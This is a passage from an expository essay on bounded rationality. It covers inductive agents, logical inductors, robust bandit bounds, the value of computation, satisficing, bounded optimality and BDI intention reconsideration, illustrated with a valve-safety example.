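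A hypothesis is any procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised for them. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

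- No overestimation: in the limit, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- Coverage: if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record over the rejections must fall without limit.

The second condition stops the agent from dismissing a hypothesis's attractive promise without testing it. To keep rejecting the hypothesis, the agent has to keep testing it and keep getting bad results.

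Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by auctioning each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overpromise lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to an infinite amount, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more.

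A bet on π shows how the two conditions work together. In each round the agent can take a known payoff x or bet on a remote binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always taking x and always betting both earn an average of 0.5 per round, while betting only when x is 0.3 earns an average of 0.6.

An agent could choose anything and still obey the ban on overestimation by always estimating zero, so the ban alone does not lead the agent to this policy. But one hypothesis recommends the known payoff and promises exactly x. The payoff always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x.

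Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield an average reward of 0.5, and its record rises by about 0.01 per test. So the agent's estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same reasoning works for any promise below 0.5, such as 0.499.

So in the long run, the agent must estimate at least 0.5 when x is 0.3 and at least 0.7 when x is 0.7, an average of at least 0.6. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by following the sensible policy in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

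Two general theorems extend this example. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lₜ in each round t, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of the Lₜ. This protects it from schemes that steadily extract money, because it could always have taken the option that guarantees Lₜ. If it can instead identify an option whose payoffs look random to it, with a mean of μₜ in round t, its average reward in the limit is at least the average of the μₜ. The agent therefore does at least as well in the limit as someone who values such lotteries at their expected payoff, even if the payoffs are the fixed results of a calculation.

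The theory also applies to agents that play games against each other. Suppose two agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who defects gets at least 0.3, whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both agents will average at least 0.3 in the limit. They also prove that, for any pattern of play giving each player more than 0.3, there are agents of this kind that converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

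One such pattern is constant cooperation, even though the agents care only about the reward in the current round. An agent that expects a reward of 0.7 has to test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts 0.9. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, each test yields only 0.3, the hypothesis's record worsens, and the agent may go on cooperating. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting, because they compare their rewards with what they would have received by defecting in the rounds when they cooperated.

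The theory guarantees each agent a minimum average payoff but does not determine how the agents will behave. They could also settle into a pattern in which both cooperate half the time and only the first cooperates the other half, which gives the first an average of 0.35 and the second 0.85.

### One decision, and tests that do harm

The technician can't use any of these guarantees to decide what to do today. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, the result is still a logical inductor. So on any given day, a credence of 0.95, 0.999 or even zero that the valve is harmless is compatible with the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise accept that their agent may not bet sensibly on π at first and behaves reasonably only in the limit.

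Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general method for calculating how long to wait before relying on a logical inductor. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the price will stay above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the prices after the stated days. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so we would eventually see a price that was too low. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic. Bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims that a calculation of known length will settle, which probably include claims about a wiring diagram.

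Disasters can also have no effect on an average over an infinite series. An agent that causes an accident in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on will cause infinitely many accidents without changing its average reward in the limit.

The coverage condition is worse, because it can require accidents. Suppose the technician faces a similar valve at a different plant every day. We can rescale her utilities so that an accident is worth 0, opening a harmless valve is worth 1 and shutting down is worth about 0.985. One hypothesis always recommends opening the valve and promises 1. If she nearly always shuts down, she earns about 0.985 and can't keep estimating more than that, so she rejects this hypothesis again and again. The condition allows this only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit. A test lowers the record by 1 if it causes an accident and leaves it unchanged if the valve is harmless.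 She may therefore keep shutting down only if her tests cause an unlimited number of accidents.

She can make the tests rarer and rarer, but that only postpones the harm. If each test has an independent 5% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in fourteen tests is above one half.

The criterion doesn't account for permanent damage from an accident, because it applies to the decisions the agent goes on to face, and those may depend on its earlier choices. An agent that has ruined its future, so that every option now gives zero reward, can satisfy the criterion perfectly by estimating zero and continuing to test any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward. This is a limit on the theory's scope, not an error, since Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately study agents that maximise the current reward regardless of later consequences.

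One remedy is to leave out hypotheses that recommend dangerous acts. The definition allows this, since it works for any set of hypotheses. But someone has to know which acts are dangerous before the agent starts learning, and we may have wanted the agent to learn whether an unfamiliar act is dangerous.

Logical inductors avoid the problem because they learn from proofs. A trader that wrongly bets a valve is harmless loses imaginary money when the calculation is finished, and nobody has to open the valve. This suits the technician's case, where the diagram contains the answer, but it would not help if the diagram were wrong.

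### Finite-time bounds and sets of probabilities

More recent work gives guarantees for a stated number of rounds in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's outcome. Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced a version in which a hypothesis h assigns each action x a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than a single distribution. This set, h(x), is called a credal set. In each round, nature may use any distribution in h(x), and its choice may depend on the learner's past behaviour.

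In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that sets of probability distributions are more realistic than a single one, because an exact probabilistic model of the physical world would be far too large for any agent inside it. For example, a household robot may be able to assign fixed probabilities to its own movements but only a range of probabilities to what people will do.

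The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set:

v(x) = the minimum, over all P in h(x), of the expected reward of x under P.

Let V* be the value of the best action under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret over T rounds is T·V* minus its expected total reward. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, a learner can keep its regret from growing faster than about √T. At that rate, the average regret per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Their method is not computationally efficient, which is a serious gap in a theory for limited agents.

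*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) closes the gap for the case where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. Its learner runs in polynomial time and still has regret of about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also shows that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient learning of this kind may not extend much further.

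Infra-Bayesianism is a related theory that also judges an option by its worst case over a set. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), each member of this set has an offset term as well as a probabilistic part, unlike the members of an ordinary credal set.

Using a set of probabilities instead of a single one can make a decision more cautious. With a credence of 0.99 that the valve is harmless, the technician's expected utility for opening it is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1000 = −0.1, which is better than the −5 for shutting down. If she instead considers every probability from 0.97 to 0.999 and judges each act by its worst case, opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 1000 = −20.3, so she shuts down. We can adapt the threshold definition of safety by counting an act as safe at level t only if every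 distribution in the set gives it a probability of at least t of avoiding the bad outcome.

Sets are less suited to unfinished calculations. Each digit of π is simply 0 or 1, so a true hypothesis about the bet on π must allow for both certainties, and the worst case is a payoff of 0. The guaranteed value of the choice is then only the known payoff x, even when x is 0.3 and betting on the digit would do better. (An efficient learner that could not tell the digits from coin tosses would do as well on them as on coin tosses, but this needs a separate assumption.)

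The new bounds also don't prevent harmful experiments. In the simplest algorithm that Kosoy and Pathak describe, the learner records which average outcomes it considers possible for each action. If it has no record for some action, it plays that action to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the action whose worst case looks best. It plays each chosen action for a block of rounds, with a recommended length of about T^(2/3), where T is the total number of rounds planned. With a million rounds planned, it would begin by playing an unknown action about 10,000 times in a row.

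The regret bound counts accidents as lost reward. On the technician's rescaled utilities, a total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would allow about 100 accidents. The bound also assumes that the learner can choose from the same actions in every round, so it does not cover an accident that destroys the plant. The range from 0.97 to 0.999 could protect the technician on her first day, but only because she had it before she began experimenting.

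## The cost of thinking

The technician can't try thousands of valves before opening her first, but she could study the diagram if she had time. Suppose she can now delay the plant for an hour, at some cost, to trace the wiring and find out for certain whether opening the valve is harmless. Whether to delay is itself a decision, and we can analyse it with the same arithmetic as before.

### The value of a computation

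The value of a computation is the expected utility of the best choice after doing it, minus the expected utility of the best choice now, minus the cost of doing it. The technician's best choice now is to shut down, which is worth −5. If she calculates first, she has a 0.95 chance of finding that she can open the valve and a 0.05 chance of finding that she must shut down:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25

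This is 14.25 better than −5, so the hour is worth spending if the delay lowers utility by less than 14.25. Her colleague, with a credence of 0.999, would open the valve at once, with an expected utility of 8.99. Calculating first would raise that to 9.985, so the colleague should wait only if the delay lowers utility by less than 0.995.

A computation that can't change the choice has no value. Suppose the technician has only a quick check, which passes every harmless valve but also passes 30% of harmful ones. If the valve passes, her credence that it is harmless rises to 0.95/0.965, or 0.9845. That is just below the break-even point of 0.9851, so she would shut down whatever the result. But if she has two such checks with independent errors, only 9% of harmful valves will pass both. She should open the valve if it passes both, and her expected utility before any costs is

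0.95 × 10 + 0.0045 × (−1000) + 0.0455 × (−5) = 4.77.

Neither check is worth doing on its own, but together they are worth 9.77. An agent that looks only one step ahead will miss this. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards and subtracting the cost of the whole sequence. The agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive value. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* instead gives the agent a fixed budget of N units of effort to divide among the actions it could evaluate. The agent then takes the action that looks best.

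The two checks also raise the chance that the technician causes an accident from zero to 0.45%, because without them she would shut down.

In 1971 I. J. Good gave the name type II rationality to "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as Russell and Subramanian quote him in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Type I rationality leaves those costs out. Good saw that the mathematics for deciding whether to run an experiment also applies to deciding whether to think, if the agent has credences about what its thinking will show. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, compares thinking to asking oneself a question without yet knowing the answer. Ideally, an agent's present estimates should match, on average, the ones it expects to reach, as a logical inductor's do in the long run. Practical programs often violate this condition because they learn rough estimates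 of what their computations are worth from experience, but they can still do well. Icard reports that one such program, by Russell and Eric Wefald, searched for moves in the board game Othello thirteen times more efficiently than a standard method.

### Choosing how to choose

Icard also works through an example of Hacking's, in which a scientist can either try to calculate a probability exactly or estimate it by simulation. In Icard's version, the scientist has to tell the local authorities whether the roads will be icy. Either method costs 2.5. There is a 60% chance that the exact calculation is infeasible, and for a cost of 1 the scientist can find out beforehand. Icard's payoffs and probabilities give these values:

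| Plan | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|
| Report ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Find out whether the exact calculation is feasible, then pick a method | 2.35 |

(Icard's own figures for the last two plans are lower because of an arithmetical slip, but the last plan still comes first.)

The table leaves out the time it takes to draw it up. Choosing how to choose is also a choice, and it takes time and effort too. This is called the regress problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. You can pick a sum, or first pick a method for working out the sum, or first think about how to pick a method, and so on. Savage suspected in 1954 that any attempt to treat calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

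Hacking's answer was that the costs soon become too small to matter. Ten minutes with a pencil can save hours of computer time, so it makes sense to ignore the ten minutes. Icard agrees about the example but points out that costs need not shrink in general and may grow. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent has more states and actions to consider at each higher level of metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Perfect metareasoning would therefore probably do worse than none in many settings.

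Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls a regress harmless if, from some level on, every further level leads to the same decision. His example of a harmful one is a firm that pays programmers to write a rule giving the best output for each possible wage. A rule costs more if it covers more different outputs. If the wage turns out to be $20, and the best output at that wage is 500 units, the firm would have done better with the cheaper rule "produce 500, whatever the wage". But to choose among such one-line rules, the firm needs a higher rule that matches each wage to one of them. The higher rule is as varied as the original, so the same complaint applies to it, and to the rule at every further level, unless one output is best at every wage.

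Mongin concludes that optimising is irrational in such cases, because the firm's own standard rules out the method it used. In this example, however, the firm produces 500 units whichever level's recommendation it follows, and only the recommended method of reaching that figure changes. Mongin also says that the result depends on the wage affecting costs at every level.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether a theorist could ever finish listing a limited agent's options. Suppose someone can have either $100 or a sum that depends on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. He can take either one, or test the number first. He may not know how hard the test is, so the list should also include looking up algorithms in a book, and he may be unsure about that too. Each addition brings new uncertainty and therefore new options. Lipman proves that the list is eventually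 complete, meaning that it already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Completing it may take transfinitely many rounds of additions, with further rounds after all those numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The agent does not have to think through any of these rounds, because the theorist constructs the list. Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the agent picks whatever seems best to him. The construction shows that we can consistently describe a limited agent as optimising according to his own perceptions. But it tells us little about what he will do, since Lipman allows that those perceptions may be totally inaccurate. Thorstad doubts that such a list has much to do with the problems that limited agents face.

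Icard prefers to stop the regress through the agent's design. The agent has a monitor that needs little computation and determines only whether to think or act, based on a few cues such as how much is at stake. If the result is to think, the agent can consider anything, including how to think, and then the monitor runs again. The monitor is a reflex, so the agent never deliberates about what the monitor's result should be. Icard has not tested this design, but similar shortcuts work elsewhere. A program that selects one of three sorting algorithms based only on the list's length sorts faster than any of the three alone.

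Some such reflex seems unavoidable. If consulting decision theory is deliberation, and the theory sometimes recommends acting without deliberating, then an agent cannot consult the theory before every choice. Agents can also deliberate less by settling some choices in advance, as people do when they plan.

### Good methods and bad choices

A sensible method can lead to a poor choice. Thorstad describes someone who books a hotel room for a conference by satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets preset standards. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one for nearly $150. The method saves her effort, but she would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side.

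Herbert Simon, the economist who founded the study of bounded rationality, would have called her booking rational. In 1976 he said that behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, she was right to book the room if satisficing was a reasonable way to choose it.

Thorstad argues against this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. There is evidence that they know they might be wrong. They may also be right not to check every quick answer, since checking takes effort and quick answers are usually good enough. If so, Simon's view implies that answering 10 cents is not irrational.

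Another way to defend the hotel booking is to lower the standard for actions. Michael Slote holds that an act is right if it is good enough. He accepts that a person may then sell her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational. Lowering the standard also doesn't explain why people take back their answers when someone points out the mistake. Nor does it end the regress, though Jon Elster hoped it would. Someone who stops deliberating and acts has no guarantee of a satisfactory result, and deciding what level is acceptable can take a lot of thought.

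Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, by what would be best at that level. The time and effort spent thinking count when we judge a method, but not when we judge a booking. The hotel guest therefore chose a good method and made a bad booking. We don't need to solve all the levels together, because each poses its own decision problem. A limited agent probably faces only the first few levels, where it has real options.

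These verdicts are plausible, but they depend on which credences we use to judge the act. Someone who is sure the ball costs 10 cents would maximise expected utility by her own credences if she bet on it. We can call the bet irrational only if we use the credences she ought to have. Those can't be the credences of a logically omniscient agent, because then shutting down would be irrational for the technician whenever the valve is in fact harmless. So even if we separate the levels, we still need a theory of reasonable credences for limited agents. Separating them does help with safety claims, because an act can cause an accident however good the method behind it was.

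### Aspirations

A satisficer needs no utilities and no probabilities. If gᵢ(x) is how well option x scores on goal i, and aᵢ is the level she aspires to, she takes the first option x she finds for which

gᵢ(x) ≥ aᵢ for every goal i.

An excellent score on one goal can't make up for a shortfall on another. The hotel guest missed a good room because of this, but it is what we want from a safety rule. If one of the technician's aspirations is to keep the chance of an accident below 1%, she won't make an exception for any amount of profit. At a credence of 0.95, she rejects opening the valve and chooses the shutdown. However, she treats an option that barely meets the limit as no worse than one with no risk at all.

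The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people adjust their aspirations, which *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises and adapts. Each goal has a scale of steps, and an urgency order determines which goal to raise first. If some option meets every aspiration with room to spare, the agent raises the most urgent goal it can by one step. If no option meets them all, the agent lowers one designated goal, the retreat variable, by one step and looks again. A hotel guest whose retreat variable is distance would extend her search to six miles and find the $100 room.

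The same process would be dangerous if it lowered the standard for safety after every failed search. Hegelich and colleagues, who build decision software for AI agents, therefore add floors below which no aspiration may fall. Their program rejects all the options if every one breaches a floor. In one set of tests, it correctly rejected everything in all 80 cases where no option was acceptable. In another set, where a safe option was available, it chose that option 71% of the time and rejected everything in the other cases. Because the program compares the floors with its own estimates of each option, the floors protect only when those estimates are right.

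### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by its program instead of its individual choices. Let M be a machine, and consider all the programs it can run. For each possible environment e, let p(e) be its probability and V(l, M, e) the utility of what happens when M runs program l in e. A program is bounded-optimal if it maximises

V(l, M) = the sum, over all environments e, of p(e) · V(l, M, e).

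An agent can always meet this standard in principle, because the comparison includes only programs that its machine can run.

In Russell and Subramanian's simplest example, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. Running them takes 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their recommendations are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent then has to act on the best rule it has finished.

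| Program | Value |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No other program does better than 0.25. If the agent knew the deadline was ten seconds away, it should run the 7-second rule and get 0.7.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. At six letters a minute, running an optimised sequence of neural networks gave results about 7% better than running the best single network, with no extra computing power.

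The designer still has to find the best program, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which program plays the best tournament chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. They therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well in sufficiently complex environments as any other program on the original machine. One of their constructions meets this standard even if the designer does not know when deadlines will fall.

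### Simple rules in people

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which uses a similar idea to explain how people think. It assumes that people use whichever mental procedure the brain can carry out that has the highest expected utility, after accounting for the time and mental effort it takes.

For example, suppose a driver's experience implies that the north road is faster on 70% of days, but she can only use that experience by imagining one journey at a time. If she guesses, she will choose the faster road half the time. If she imagines one journey and takes the road that is faster in it, she will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, this rises to about 61%, and it can never exceed 70%. If the effort of imagining each journey outweighs a gain of less than two percentage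 points in accuracy, she should stop after one. She will then take the south road on 30% of days, even though her experience implies that the north road is more likely to be faster, so anyone predicting her choices has to allow for such errors. Icard notes that taking a single sample, like imagining one journey, is often best under reasonable assumptions about the effort involved.

Researchers who study ecological rationality judge a rule by how well it suits the environment where people use it. The approach's best-known advocate, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argues that ignoring information can improve accuracy as well as save effort. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this on 20 real data sets. The task was to say which of two items scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. A rule called Take the Best checks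 the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that differs between the two items. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on the data used to fit it | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the original data better, but partly by fitting chance patterns that did not recur in new data. Take the Best used less than a third as many clues and predicted the new data more accurately.

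### Is bounded rationality a kind of optimisation?

Russell, Lieder and Griffiths treat bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. Gigerenzer objects that an agent that must judge whether each further step of thought is worth taking needs more knowledge and computation than one that doesn't.

The objection holds against type II rationality as a procedure for the agent to follow, but it is weaker against bounded optimality, because a program can be optimal without calculating that it is. Icard compares this to a maze. A designer who knows the maze can build a robot that takes the best route, but "take the best route" is useless advice to someone entering for the first time, who would do better to try the leftmost path first and backtrack when necessary.

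A bounded-optimal program also need not choose as the standard model describes. Camara's theorem implies that for some goals, an efficient program must violate the expected-utility axioms to guarantee any fixed share of the best possible result.

But the optimum depends on which programs the agent could run, what resources they use and how likely each environment is. A mail sorter's designers can measure these. Nobody can list them for a person choosing a career, and a theorist who picks them after seeing the person's behaviour could make almost any choice look optimal. Icard accepts that adding assumptions about algorithms and resources gives theorists more chances to be wrong. Mongin reads Simon as holding that optimising and satisficing are both forms of rational choice, and that which is better depends on the circumstances. That seems right for agents, but theorists will find optimisation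 useful where they can check the constraints independently. Elsewhere, a tested rule such as Take the Best may be the better guide.

### From a good rule to a safe action

In all of these theories except satisficing, the measure of a method is its average result, and a method with a high average can still cause accidents. Suppose the technician uses her two quick checks on a similar valve every day. She averages 4.77 a day before any deduction for checking, compared with −5 if she always shuts down, but she also causes an accident about once every 222 days. If those are her only options and the deduction is small, the bounded-optimal program is to rely on the checks, even though it causes accidents.

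A good record can still support a claim that an action is probably safe. If today's valve has passed both checks and she knows nothing else that sets it apart, the chance that it is harmful is 0.0045/0.9545, or about 0.47%, so opening it is safe at the 99.5% level. But suppose she notices that it has an unusual relay, and each check passes half of the harmful valves that have one. The chance that it is harmful is then 0.0125/0.9625, or about 1.3%, so her record over all valves, though unchanged, no longer supports the claim about this one.

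An efficient method usually can't meet the alternative goal of doing well after every possible piece of evidence, as Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Liu's agent receives a signal and knows exactly what process produced it, as an investor may know a firm's accounting procedures, but still has to work out what the signal implies. The agent wants at least a fraction c of the best available expected payoff after every signal. Unless P = NP, an efficient method can achieve this for every process only if c is no higher than the fraction the agent could guarantee by ignoring the signal and always taking the same action. This holds even with only two possible signals.

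In the valve example, adding 1,001 to each utility makes them all positive. Opening a harmless valve is then worth 1,011, shutting down is worth 996, and an accident is worth 1. Always shutting down guarantees at least 996/1,011 of the best payoff, or about 98.5%, and no efficient method can guarantee 98.6%. These percentages depend on the number we added, but the limit is always the share that the best single action guarantees. Like Camara's theorem, the result applies to methods that must handle every case, and it doesn't show that any particular wiring diagram is hard to analyse.

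Liu also shows that the task becomes manageable if the method only has to do well most of the time and there are few possible signals. The agent can then simulate the process many times and count how often each signal appears in each state. This method is weakest for rare signals, which may include the warnings that matter most. A warning that appears once in a million runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 simulations.

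We can guarantee something about a single action if we can prove it about every run of the program that chooses the action. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter has a rule that takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin, so it has an answer even if the next letter arrives at once. The technician could likewise start with shutting down as her answer, trace the wiring, and switch to opening only if she finishes a proof that opening is harmless. Her action is then safe whenever the deadline arrives, provided that the diagram is correct, the proof has no mistakes, and the plant can safely wait and shut down.

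An optimising agent may decide that the guarantee isn't worth the thinking it requires. Suppose the hour spent tracing the wiring lowers the technician's utility by 12, and each quick check lowers it by 1. Tracing then gives her an expected utility of 9.25 − 12, or −2.75, while the two checks give her at least 4.77 − 2, or 2.77. If she maximises expected utility with these losses included, she will use the checks and accept the 0.45% chance of an accident.

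## Plans and intentions

People avoid a lot of thinking by settling some matters in advance. Someone who decided last week to attend a meeting at one o'clock spends this morning working out how to get there, rather than comparing the meeting with everything else she could do at one. The standard model leaves this out. Its agent has only credences and utilities, and uses them either to rank its options afresh each time or, in Savage's version, to choose one complete policy for life. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that limited agents also need intentions, and that these are not just strong desires.

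An agent can reasonably want both to go to a meeting and to stay at home. An intention to go settles the question. She then has to find a way to get there, she stops considering options that would keep her away, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will be there. She also escapes the regress of deciding how to decide, at least for this question.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), derive several requirements on plans from these roles. An agent's plans should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, because otherwise she could not carry them all out. They should be fairly stable, because an agent who keeps reconsidering her plans saves no effort by making them. They should also be partial, because the details of a distant future are rarely worth working out, though she must fill in the means in time to act. Leaving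 details open also avoids conflicts. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book somehow, since she could use a card.

Some philosophers and computer scientists think this gives intentions too large a role. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum would give the main role in practical rationality back to actions. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella 2002) tries to explain commitment using only beliefs, desires and the effort of planning. Boella's agent starts with rough plans and a range of expected utility for each. If going by train is worth between 4 and 9 and driving between 2 and 3, the agent drops driving without working out a route. It refines the remaining plans until the expected gain from more planning is less than the effort required, and the best partial plan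 then becomes its intention. The agent sticks to this plan because looking for another isn't worth the effort. Even if Boella is right, an agent may need to store its plans separately from its desires, since it uses them differently.

### A robot with a repair plan

The 1988 architecture stores an agent's beliefs, her desires, the plans she has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving things. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. It works like this:

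1. Rosie intends to fix a terminal's faulty display. The plan is partial, because it leaves open how.
2. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete the plan. Picture tubes often burn out, so it proposes replacing the tube.
3. A compatibility filter checks the proposal against Rosie's other plans. It conflicts with none of them, so it passes to deliberation, which would weigh it against any rivals. Rosie adopts it and sets off with a new tube.
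4. At the terminal, Rosie discovers that the contrast is turned off. An opportunity analyser, which proposes options when the agent notices a change, proposes turning it up.
5. This conflicts with the plan to fix the display by replacing the tube, so it fails the compatibility filter.
6. A filter override, running alongside, contains conditions for suspending a plan. A much cheaper repair meets one of them, so Rosie deliberates again and turns up the contrast.

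The override only prompts deliberation, after which Rosie could have kept the original plan. Both parts of the filter must also take much less computation than deliberation, or they would save none. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two actions overlap in time and place. They accept that a filter this simple may be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking options that don't.

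### When to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with her plan makes her reconsider the plan, and bold when it does not. Either response can be a mistake, as Rosie's other repairs show.

| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Switches to a much cheaper repair |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repairs it, but gains less than the deliberation cost |
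| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Yes | Keeps the plan, having wasted the deliberation |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rightly saves the effort |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would disrupt important work | No | Uses the worse tube, but does better overall |

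No override can get every case right. If it triggered deliberation only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberation and take the new option. But an imperfect override can still be useful. Suppose rival options turn up 100 times, and each deliberation lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit. Switching would gain 5 units on ten of those occasions and nothing on the others. An agent who always reconsiders gains 50 units and loses 100, for a net loss of 50, while one who never reconsiders breaks even. An agent whose override triggers deliberation 20 times, including on eight of the ten good opportunities, gains 40 units and loses 20, for a net gain of 20.

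Researchers tested such policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by filling holes, which appear and disappear as it moves. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in which the agent only had to reach a hole. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent reconsidered only after finishing its current plan, and a third did so after a fixed number of ticks.

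Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, writes that Kinny and Georgeff found bold agents do best in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents do best in very fast-changing ones. But their experiments showed an advantage for caution only when planning took little time and the bold agent was blindly committed, so that it kept heading for a hole that had already vanished.

Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, with 14 degrees of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 runs of each combination. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports that the most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The gap was largest at middling rates and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. In a slow world, the agent usually has time to think anyway. In a fast one, less thinking saves more time, but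 each missed opportunity also matters more because the agent can complete so few tasks. These experiments measured points, so we can't infer from them how a committed agent would respond to signs of an accident.

Pollack and Ringuette's original override compared the points available from two holes. This takes little computation but doesn't suit every goal. An agent that needs just one more point to reach its target should notice a one-point hole beside it, even if it is heading for a hole worth more. Comparing the overall value of the two options would handle such cases but take nearly as much computation as deliberation.

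Cariani's 2024 proposal is to compare options on single dimensions of value that the agent can check at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if, on at least one such dimension i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

where dᵢ measures value on that dimension and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the agent is heading for a five-point hole nearby when a seven-point hole appears far away. With a threshold of 1 for points, it reconsiders, and may then decide that the new hole is too distant. The rule applies only to options that answer the same question as an existing intention, such as which hole to fill next.

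This rule is more general than counting points, but someone still has to choose the dimensions and thresholds, and Cariani leaves it to future simulations to test the rule against rival policies. The rule also can't respond to a danger the agent would have to calculate. If risk is one of the dimensions, a reading on a pressure gauge can prompt the agent to reconsider, but a danger implied by a wiring diagram can't if the agent hasn't noticed it.

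### Logics of belief, desire and intention

Computer scientists have also tried to state exactly what commitment involves. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) define intention in terms of beliefs and persistent goals. Their most strongly committed agent keeps a goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that she can't.

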